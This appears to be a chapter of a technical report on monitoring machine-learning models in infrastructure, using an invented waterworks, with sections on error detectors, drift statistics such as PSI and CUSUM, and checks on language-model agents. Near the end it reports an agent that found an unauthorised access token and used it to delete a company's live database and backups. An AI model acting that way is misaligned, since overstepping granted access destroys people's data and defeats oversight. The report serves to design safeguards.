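The term "out-of-model-scope" comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Researchers had already built detectors for a model's errors, but many recent monitors had been scored only on how well they recognised unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues argued that this was a poor proxy for detecting errors.

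They argue in part that nobody can say exactly where "unusual" begins. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, one model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images already differed from the training data at the first step, but a monitor that rejected them all would have thrown away four correct answers for every error it stopped.

Their main experiment used 27 test datasets, each of which combined ordinary images with unusual ones. The unusual images showed objects the model had never learned to name in nine datasets, were brightened, blurred or pixelated in another nine, and were altered deliberately to fool the model in the last nine. Testing each dataset on two network architectures gave 54 combinations. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and measure what share of the model's errors it caught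 (recall) and what share of the images it rejected were ones the model had got wrong (precision).

On unfamiliar objects, the perfect detector had a precision of 1, since a model can't correctly classify an object outside its list of answers. But its median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the model's errors. The missed errors were on ordinary images, which an OOD detector accepts by design. Recall was worse on the altered images, and precision also fell because the model often classified them correctly. A real OOD detector would also misjudge which images are OOD.

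The researchers also compared six real monitors, including a softmax monitor and one that applied the Mahalanobis distance to internal values. The ranking depended on the task. A monitor called Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the internal values from training and rejects anything outside them. It caught the most model errors by a clear margin, but it wasn't notably better than the others at recognising unusual images. An operator who chose a monitor from published OOD scores could therefore pick the wrong one for catching model errors.

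When they left out the training images that the model had misread, the box monitor's average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77 with almost no loss of precision. A waterworks could easily do the same by excluding the hours when the model's dose turned out to be wrong.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and precision leave out how often the model fails in the first place and how much useful work the monitor blocks. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include both. In the simplest version, every answer is right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects it:

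- **Safety gain** is the share of all answers that are wrong and that the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard** is the share that are wrong and that the monitor accepts.
- **Availability cost** is the share that are right but that the monitor rejects.

The first two add up to the model's error rate. A monitor's ordinary accuracy is 1 minus the sum of the residual hazard and the availability cost. A missed error and a needless rejection therefore lower accuracy by the same amount, though they are seldom equally bad in infrastructure.

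The full version compares what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor, instead of relying on the counts. This can change the verdict on a monitor. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian, most with some fault in the camera image. The monitor looked good when scored frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored it on accidents and driving time instead. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of those. The availability cost rose to 0.800, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

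False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In a second case, the monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected a safe site, there might not be another, and on some images the monitor's safety gain was negative. The shut-off valve at the waterworks poses a similar problem.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these measures to test all three kinds of monitor on their model that finds runways for landing aircraft. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The model missed the runway or marked the wrong area in 20.2% of the test images.

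The envelope monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the image is) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the values that correct detections produced in the model's last layer before the output. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

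| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Envelope | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.685 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.772 |
| Envelope and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.598 |
| Envelope and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.670 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
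| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.584 |

Using all three monitors gives the highest safety gain but the lowest ordinary accuracy, and using none does the reverse. Each monitor alone caught roughly a fifth of the errors, and the OMS monitor had less than half the availability cost of the others. Together they caught 48% of the errors, so they mostly caught different ones, but they also rejected 39% of the correct answers.

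The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of all images and achieved a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting images at random at the same rate would have achieved about 0.082 (0.408 × 0.202), which is not far below that. The OMS monitor alone did about twice as well as chance, while the other two barely beat it. This comparison is a little unfair to the envelope monitor, which is meant to reject conditions that nobody approved, even if the model happens to cope with them. But Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

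In a second test, the researchers corrupted the images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position stayed the same, so an envelope monitor couldn't have detected the damage. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error, while the OMS monitor caught only about 6%. Dario and colleagues explain that an OMS monitor relies on the model's own processing, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. They recommend filtering out clearly unusual inputs first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

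The OOD monitor also had weaknesses. Under medium frosted blur it caught only 16% of the model's errors, perhaps because that blur barely changes the four properties the monitor measures. In the thickest fog it rejected about 95% of images, although the model was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues consider such rates acceptable because these conditions are rare, but floods are among the rare conditions at a waterworks.

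### Tests on plant and grid data

The distinction between unusual inputs and wrong answers applies to plant sensors as well as images. The three measures also apply, because calculating them requires only a record of which answers were right, but the performance figures from images don't carry over. A dosing model has three inputs rather than a camera's many thousands of pixels, which makes distances easier to compute and physical checks possible. But each sensor reading depends on earlier ones, and most OOD methods were developed for images and language. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on records of several variables over time and found that most of the leading methods had limited success.

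Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, provide a closer test, with data from two water testbeds and an industrial one. They studied five cyberattack detectors, each of which predicts how the plant should behave and measures the difference from what the sensors report. They applied the Mahalanobis formula to those differences and set the limit to flag 1% of normal readings in the training data. For four of the detectors, the same limit flagged about 80% of later normal readings from the water treatment testbed. At the invented waterworks, that would mean about 230 false alarms a day.

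The fifth detector, GeCo, which derives its process models automatically from normal operation, flagged only 1.3%. This is weak evidence that a model of the process is the better foundation, because GeCo was poor at separating attacks from normal operation at the water distribution testbed, and all five detectors separated them fairly well at the industrial testbed. These are also tests of attack detection, which is a different task from catching an AI controller's errors. They do show that a false-alarm rate from the training data may not hold in the running plant. Normal operation at the treatment testbed had moved away from the training data during the recording, and a monitor that checks one reading at a time can't distinguish such a shift from a long series of separate faults.

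Cerar and colleagues tested a cautious design on seven months of data from Slovenia's grid operator. Their tool estimates how long a short circuit can last before the grid's generators fall out of step. It looks for past grid states with exactly the same lines switched on and off, averages the results of earlier simulations, and gives no answer if it finds no match. It answered in almost every case on a synthetic grid, but in 73% of cases on the Slovenian data, and in only 56% when limited to earlier records, as it would be in live operation. Each unanswered case needs a full simulation. The matching rule may be stricter than necessary, because all the lines whose status varied belonged to neighbouring grids.

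The same study tested whether distance from past cases gives useful warning of error. On the Slovenian grid, distance was the best of seven indicators, and setting aside the most distant cases reduced the average error among the rest. On the synthetic grid, using distance was worse than setting cases aside at random. Agreement among the retrieved results was useful on both grids and was the best indicator on the synthetic one. An operator therefore can't take a distance limit, or even the choice of indicator, from another site. The operator has to test the monitor on the plant's own records, including known errors, before relying on its alarms.

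## Detecting gradual change over time

When normal operation shifted at the water treatment testbed, most detectors that evaluated each reading separately flagged most later readings. A drift monitor instead compares a series of recent readings with those that engineers recorded at approval, so it can detect a change too small to stand out in any single reading. Detection takes longer because enough readings have to accumulate before the comparison is meaningful.

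### Changed inputs and changed answers

In input drift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a waterworks treats more cloudy water after a wet month. Water of a given turbidity and temperature still needs the same chlorine dose as before. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose a factory upstream starts to discharge ammonia, which uses up chlorine. Flow, temperature and turbidity look as they did in spring, but water that used to need 1.2 mg/l of chlorine now needs 1.8 mg/l.

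*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes input drift as a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and concept drift as a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of correct answers for a given input. Input drift is also called data drift, feature drift or covariate shift. A data fault can look like either kind of drift. If turbidity seems to double overnight, the cause may be a storm, a fouled meter or a software update that changed the units, and staff need maintenance logs and weather records to tell which.

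Input drift is often harmless. It can even reduce errors, if the model is better on the inputs that have become more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore argue, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, that an alarm should depend on whether the model's errors have increased.

Concept drift usually does harm, and no monitor can detect it from the model's inputs and outputs alone, whatever algorithm it uses. The model receives the same readings from the river with the ammonia as from the river without it, and sets the same doses. A monitor that reads only those inputs and doses must therefore be equally likely to raise an alarm on either river. If it would catch the ammonia 90% of the time, it would also raise a false alarm on the clean river 90% of the time.

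The monitor therefore needs either some ground truth or an added assumption. At the waterworks, the analyser at the tank outlet comes close to ground truth because it measures the remaining chlorine. One common assumption is that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, which rules out concept drift. Another is that the mix of correct answers has changed but the inputs that go with each answer have not. Podkopaev and Ramdas call both assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, while mutations may change its symptoms.

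Many operators assume, without saying so, that a model is still accurate if its inputs and predictions haven't drifted. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and noted that engineers use drift in inputs or predictions as a proxy for accuracy because ground truth is often unavailable while the system runs. Drift is a reasonable early warning, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

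### The population stability index

The best-known measure of input drift comes from bank lending. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the inputs into classes and compares each class's share at approval, *q*, with its share now, *p*:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

When a class grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Suppose engineers at the waterworks sort turbidity readings into three classes:

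| Turbidity | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 40% | −0.20 × ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.081 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.008 |
| Cloudy | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.137 |
| Total | | | 0.23 |

Cloudy water accounts for more than half of the total, even though its share changed less than clear water's, because the formula gives extra weight to classes that started small.

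By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25, like the waterworks', calls for investigation, and anything higher suggests rebuilding the model. These cut-offs come from an example in Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues point out in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) that Lewis did not tie them to a particular size of shift or to the number of observations.

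The number of observations strongly affects the index. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples per case. With 50 observations in ten classes and no shift, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. With 500 observations, it almost never reached 0.25, even after a shift whose true index was 0.1. They count both results as failures, but the false alarms in small samples are the more serious problem. Counting the second result as a failure seems a little harsh, since a true index of 0.1 calls only for investigation on Lewis's scale.

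The index can be roughly corrected by comparing it with its average when nothing has changed, which is about (*B* − 1)/*n*, where *B* is the number of classes and *n* is the number of independent observations. For three classes and a full day of 288 readings, that average is 0.007, so a value of 0.23 would be remarkable. For one hour of 12 readings, it is 0.17, so the plant would launch an investigation in a typical hour even if nothing had changed. An hour without any cloudy water would make the index infinite, as happens whenever a class is empty in one of the two samples (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

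Replacing the cut-offs with an ordinary significance test causes the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 loan applicants rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects "no change" with a p-value of 0.15%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.) The change is real but too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the user state the largest tolerable shift in any class, such as 5 percentage points, and then calculate a cut-off for the sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler figure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each class. For the waterworks the overlap is 40 + 30 + 10, or 80%, which a shift supervisor could understand without training, unlike the 0.23.

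Neither improvement helps detect concept drift, because the index doesn't use correct answers. It also measures each input separately, so, like the simplest OOD monitors, it misses changes in how the inputs combine.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a much older method from factory quality control. It works on any regular measurement, including the outlet chlorine or the model's error, and doesn't wait for a full sample. After each reading, the monitor updates a running total:

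$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the reading lies from its usual average, in the direction of concern, and *k* is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each time so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The alarm sounds when the running total, *S*, exceeds a limit, *h*. *S* can't fall below zero, so a long run of good readings can't offset a later fault.

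Suppose outlet chlorine normally averages 1.00 mg/l with a standard deviation of 0.10, and engineers set *k* to 0.5 and *h* to 5. The monitor below watches for a fall:

| Reading (mg/l) | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.86 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.84 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.87 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
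| 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

The eighth reading triggers the alarm. A monitor that checked only the warm-water minimum of 0.8 mg/l would not have raised one, because every reading is above it.

The allowance, *k*, determines which size of shift the monitor finds fastest. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the rule that *k* should be half the shift engineers want to catch. The rule comes from comparing how probable each reading *z* is if the average has moved by *δ* standard deviations with how probable it is if the average hasn't moved. For bell-shaped noise, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is *δ*(*z* − *δ*/2), so subtracting *δ*/2 from each reading and summing the results adds up the evidence for a shift. No other chart with the same rate of false alarms finds a shift of exactly that size sooner on average.

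The standard textbook figures for an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, with separate totals for rises and falls, are an average of 465 readings before a false alarm and 10.4 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. At one reading every 5 minutes, the waterworks would get a false alarm about every 39 hours, or four a week, and would detect the shift in 52 minutes. Simulations by SigmaXL, a supplier of statistical software, show that individual runs vary widely around these averages. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real shift.

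Badly dosed water also takes 30 minutes to reach the analyser, so the alarm comes on average 82 minutes after the fault begins, 8 minutes before that water reaches the first customer. The specified response can take another 25 minutes, so it may finish too late to protect that customer. Whether this is dangerous depends on how noisy the readings are. With a standard deviation of 0.10 mg/l, a downward shift of one standard deviation leaves the average at 0.90 mg/l, which is still safe. If the standard deviation were 0.20 mg/l, the same shift would lower the average to the limit of 0.80 mg/l, and many readings would fall below the limit long before the typical alarm. Because CUSUM measures shifts relative to ordinary noise, while disinfection depends on the actual concentration, the plant has to keep its hard limits and use CUSUM for the slow faults that those limits would catch late.

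The figures also assume that each reading is independent of the one before, but chlorine readings taken 5 minutes apart from the same tank are not. In an extreme case, the reading might change only every half hour, so each value would appear six times in a row. One value 1.4 standard deviations from the average would then add 0.9 six times, or 5.4, and trigger an alarm by itself. About one value in six lies that far out, so the plant would get a false alarm about every three hours or more often, instead of every 39 hours.

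Engineers can predict each reading from the previous ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, which are closer to independent than the readings themselves. But this can also hide the drift. If each prediction assumes that 80% of the last deviation will persist, a lasting drop of 0.10 mg/l produces one error of 0.10 and then errors of 0.02. It is safer to run CUSUM on the raw readings and set the alarm limit by replaying months of the plant's own normal records.

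### Limiting false alarms over a system's lifetime

A waterworks that accepts a false alarm every few weeks can use CUSUM. But if an alarm means withdrawing the model and repeating its approval, the operator will want to know the chance of ever having a false alarm. Ordinary tests don't usefully limit that chance. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, run once a day on fresh data, has a 97% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). Podkopaev and Ramdas show the same effect when a test is rerun on all the data collected so far. They set their test's false-alarm rate at 10%, but under continuous checking the actual rate quickly exceeded that.

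One option is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among all future tests. Under one of the schemes that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, with a total risk of 1%, the test on day 100 could have a false-alarm chance of only about 6 in 10 million, so it would miss many real faults. The scheme wastes data because it ignores how much each day's test has in common with the previous day's.

A test martingale avoids the problem by treating the monitor as a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, before each result arrives, that the model has changed. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the strategy. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make such a gambler rich:

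$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \leq \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. If the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%, the gambler's average wealth would exceed the starting stake of 1, and the game would not be fair. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, however often staff check the figure.

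In conformal tests, the bets are on the rank of each new error among past errors, because every rank is equally likely when nothing has changed. Suppose engineers keep 99 of the dosing model's errors from a period when it worked well, and only four of them are larger than today's. Today's error is then the fifth largest of 100, which gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. A gambler who expects large errors can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − *p* after each error, a factor that averages exactly 1 over all ranks. A *p* of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If every new error had a *p* of 0.05, wealth that started at 1 would pass 100 at the thirteenth error.

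### Testing for a rise in errors

A conformal test can raise an alarm on any change in the errors, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test directly for harm. The operator chooses a measure of error and a tolerance. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at approval and a lower confidence bound on the rate in operation, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The bound for the running system holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the level the operator set.

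Suppose 5% of 1,000 doses at the waterworks were wrong at approval. The plant adds a margin for uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points, roughly what Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained from 1,000 examples in a simulation, and a tolerance of 5 points. The alarm then sounds once the plant can be confident that more than 12.5% of doses are wrong.

They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Some of the corrupted images were blurred, some had a zigzag drawn over them, and some had the digit moved off-centre. Only moving the digit consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, although that change is arguably the mildest to a human eye. A second model, tested on photographs with three strengths of artificial fog, consistently triggered the alarm only in the thickest fog. A test for input drift could have flagged the harmless corruptions as well.

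When conditions keep changing, the method tests the average error since monitoring began, which can be slow to change. If the dosing model is wrong 5% of the time for 300 days and then 20% of the time, its lifetime average takes another 300 days to reach 12.5%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every reading and raising an alarm when any of them fires. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the lifetime risk. If each test has a 1% false-alarm risk, the guaranteed average is at least 100 readings, or about eight hours at the waterworks, so the individual tests have to be far stricter.

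All of this depends on ground truth, although it may arrive late or in batches. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the same problem where correct answers are scarce. The method combines many synthetic answers with a few true ones and keeps the guarantee on false alarms, according to the summary by Banerjee and Raju (2026) in *CENTRY*. Suppose a second model guesses the right dose for all 2,016 decisions in a week and, judged by those guesses, 4% of the decisions are wrong. Staff then work out the true answer for 100 of those decisions and find nine wrong, where the second model's guesses would have given only five. The corrected estimate is 4% plus the 4-point difference, or 8%. If the second model is poor, the correction becomes large and uncertain, but the true answers still keep the estimate from repeating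 that model's errors.

### Adapting to harmless change

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the speed of conformal tests without their alarms over harmless shifts. It runs two martingales side by side, one on the inputs alone and one on the errors. When the first detects a shift, the second starts to weight each past error by how much more common that kind of input has become. With the turbidity shares from the PSI example, errors on clear water would get a weight of 40/60, or 0.67, and errors on cloudy water a weight of 25/10, or 2.5. If cloudy water has always been harder to dose and there is now more of it, today's larger errors will look ordinary compared with the weighted past errors and won't trigger an alarm.

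If the errors still look too large, WATCH raises an alarm and suggests a cause. Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too extreme to adjust for when both martingales have risen, and concept drift when only the error martingale has. If a flood both muddied the river and changed its chemistry, both martingales would rise and the diagnosis would miss the concept drift.

One experiment on medical spending records changed the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases, in a way that did not harm the model's performance. The ordinary conformal test raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted and did not. Another experiment applied mild, medium and severe brightening to photographs, and WATCH raised an alarm only for the severe change.

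They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept drift, with the lifetime false-alarm risk at 1%:

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as the older test on all three datasets. Much of the gain probably comes from using the size of each error, whereas the older test counted only whether the true answer fell outside the model's predicted range. The weighting didn't add speed, since ordinary conformal tests were just as fast. The advantage also shrank when the researchers dropped the lifetime guarantee and allowed a false alarm every 20,000 cases on average. On the bicycle hire data, the best version of the older method then needed 154 cases to detect the change, and WATCH needed 156.

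These delays depend on the size of the shift, so they don't carry over directly to a plant. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the general relation for a similar test, in which a smaller rise in error means a longer expected delay. The delays are also counted in cases, so the time they take depends on how often the plant learns the correct answer. If the waterworks learned the right dose for every decision straight away, 116 to 190 cases would take 10 to 16 hours. If it learned one correct answer a day from the laboratory, the same test would need four to six months, and the older one 18 months or more.

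Dependence between readings weakens the guarantee, as it does for CUSUM. In a later version of their paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem by adding a missing assumption, that each new case may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They gave a counterexample with three observations and said their own experiments were unaffected because the cases were independent. Chlorine readings at a waterworks do depend on order, because the reading at 9:05 follows from the one at 9:00, so an operator who fed them in directly could not rely on the 1% limit. Readings spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent would come closer to meeting the assumption, but detection would take longer.

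### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

An operator can use the same weights to estimate accuracy when no correct answers are available. Suppose that at approval the dosing model was wrong 2% of the time on clear water, 4% on medium and 12% on cloudy. The overall error rate was 3.6% with the original shares (0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 12) and would be 5.2% with the new ones. Unlike the PSI, this estimate shows how much the drift has probably raised the error rate. The operator could set a limit on the estimated error rate and explain that limit to a regulator.

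But the estimate assumes that the error rate within each class has stayed the same. If ammonia in the river has made a third of all doses wrong, the calculation still gives 5.2%. The calculation also fails for inputs that were absent at approval, because nobody knows the model's error rate on them and reweighting can't supply it. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise the same problem with using such weights in training, where the guarantees are typically empty if the old data don't cover the new conditions.

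Engineers can estimate a classifier's accuracy by averaging its confidence. If the average is 94%, and the model's confidence has matched its accuracy in the past, they can estimate that 94% of its answers are right. This works only while confidence continues to match accuracy. If the network is wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, the estimate will be too high. Leest and colleagues place such methods among the ways to approximate performance while correct answers are delayed. That is a sensible use, provided that the answers eventually arrive and somebody checks the earlier estimates against them.

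### Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

In spring 2020, power companies in Europe faced a large and sudden concept drift. Grid operators use forecasts to balance supply and demand, and the forecasting models relied on people using electricity as they had in the past. When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, demand fell, and the daily pattern of use in France and Italy came to resemble a Saturday's.

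In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) describe how the lockdown affected forecasts at EDF, the main French electricity supplier, where they worked. EDF's leading model added up separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. Its average error was usually around 1%, but it rose to around 5% during the first few weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

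When lockdown began in March 2020, a monitor on the weather and calendar inputs to electricity demand forecasts would have found nothing, because lockdown changed neither. Recent demand was also an input, so a monitor on that could have detected a change, but not how wrong the forecasts had become. The forecast errors were easy to detect because the grid measures actual demand every half hour. To illustrate roughly, suppose daily forecast errors normally have a standard deviation of 1.25%, and the forecasts then run 5% too high every day. Each day adds 3.5 to a CUSUM total, which passes the limit of 5 on the second day. Everyone already knew about the lockdown, though, and the harder problem was forecasting the next day's demand with a model trained on data from before it.

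Obst and colleagues tried several repairs on a model trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019. One kept the shape of each effect, such as the temperature curve, and adjusted only its strength, using a Kalman filter, which revises an estimate after every new observation. Because it had few numbers to adjust, it could learn from a few days of data. Another repair, fine-tuning, adjusted the whole model in small steps. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, so that the French forecasts could anticipate the change from the first day. Combining the forecasts improved them further, and the researchers report accuracy close to pre-pandemic levels.

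That result somewhat overstates how well the forecasts would work in practice. The study used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, to keep the data open and the comparison fair, so it left out the errors that weather forecasts would add. It also gave the Kalman filter the date of the lockdown so that the filter could change abruptly then. This wouldn't be possible for a slow change in a river's chemistry, which has no official date.

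Frequent updating has since become normal in at least some forecasting tools, including those of ERCOT and Amperon, though it is unclear whether the lockdowns prompted it. Obst and colleagues describe the trade-off any such method must make between reacting quickly to a change and performing well in stable periods.

Fast adaptation has another danger when a model controls equipment: a model that follows a real change in demand will follow a failing sensor just as readily. If the chlorine analyser slowly began to read too high, an adaptive dosing model would learn to add less chlorine, and the readings it shared with its drift monitor would stay on target. An operator who lets a model adapt therefore needs a reference that the model can't update, such as a frozen copy of the approved version, as well as the hand samples that already check the analyser.

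## Monitoring language models and agents in operations

The dosing model outputs one number, which the plant can later compare with the dose the water needed. A language model outputs text, and an agent also makes tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a command to create a work order. Suppose the invented waterworks adds an agent that plans maintenance. The agent reads technicians' requests, looks up past jobs and decides when each pump goes out of service. The plant has three pumps and needs two running to supply the town.

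Two different maintenance schedules can both be acceptable, so a monitor often has no single correct answer to check against. Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that look fine one at a time. Taking pump 2 out of service on Monday is safe, and so is taking pump 3 out on Tuesday, unless the work on pump 2 overruns and both are out at once. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) add that an agent can take different actions from the same starting point, and conclude that testers have to define what variation is acceptable instead of requiring an exact repeat.

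Reading a language model's output isn't enough to catch its errors, because a false recommendation can read as well as a true one. Choi and colleagues, whose laboratory developed a language-model assistant for grid control rooms, list hallucination (fluent but false output) among the risks that call for testing and human oversight. The person overseeing such an assistant needs other signals as well as its output.

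### Disagreement across repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, but their output can vary even when engineers turn the randomness off. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, cites research that traces part of this variation to rounding. Because of rounding, a computer's sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model chooses, and everything after that word may differ too.

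An operator can use this variation as a signal by running the same request several times and comparing the proposed actions:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs of runs that propose different actions}}{\text{all pairs of runs}}$$

Suppose the maintenance agent processes one request five times. Three runs take pump 2 out of service and two take pump 3 out. Five runs make 10 pairs, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them differ, so the disagreement rate *D* is 0.6. If four runs had agreed, it would be 0.4. The comparison has to use the actions (which pump, which day) because two runs may describe the same job in different words. The repeated runs also need simulated tools, because with live tools they could create five real work orders.

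*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested how well disagreement between a model's repeated runs predicts errors. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, averaging 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model used at most two different sequences, and 41–65% where it used four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for question difficulty. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

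That is useful for deciding which outputs staff should check, but about one in eight of the agreed answers was still wrong. The questions also had known answers, whereas maintenance planning usually has no single right answer, so disagreement may only mean that two plans are equally good. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents on 19 tasks with simulated tools and found that one measure of consistency predicted correct results while another had no significant relation to them. The operator therefore has to test a measure on known outcomes before relying on it, as with distance limits on inputs.

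### Retries and abandoned tasks

An easier signal to collect is whether the agent finishes its work. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems. The researchers ran six test scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 results matched the most common result for their scenario. Whenever the agent reached a verdict, it matched the other verdicts for that scenario. The variation came mainly from runs that stopped without an answer because they had used up their retries or reached the step limit.

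Operators can already count these events from their logs, and the count doesn't require ground truth. Suppose the maintenance agent processes 50 requests a week and has abandoned 2% of them at approval, an average of one a week. If the requests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of five or more abandoned requests in a week is about 0.3%. An alarm set at five would go off by chance about once every six years. It would not detect an agent that completes every task but does the work badly.

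An average score can hide unreliable performance on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times. The overall score barely changed (mean 67.3 out of 100, standard deviation 0.9), but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. An operator who watched only the overall score would consider this agent steady. The waterworks should therefore keep separate counts for each type of job, such as pump outages and filter cleaning.

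### Checking actions before they run

A tool call consists of a command and its details in a fixed form, so ordinary software can check it before passing it on. At the waterworks, one rule could be that at least two pumps are always available. Before each outage, the software adds the proposed job to those already under way or approved and counts the pumps that would remain. If work on pump 2 has overrun, the software blocks the outage of pump 3, although it would have allowed the same command a day earlier. The check relies on an accurate record of the plant, which has to include recent failures, such as a pump that failed an hour ago.

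These checks have to come before the action because an agent can do damage faster than anyone can respond to an alarm. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to issue the deletion command. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation, and the newer backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

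Jer Crane, the founder, published the agent's explanation, which listed the safety rules it had broken. That text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But Crane is right that system prompts (a model's standing instructions) are "advisory, not enforcing". Telling the agent not to delete anything makes deletion less likely, whereas the agent cannot delete anything using a token that lacks delete permission.

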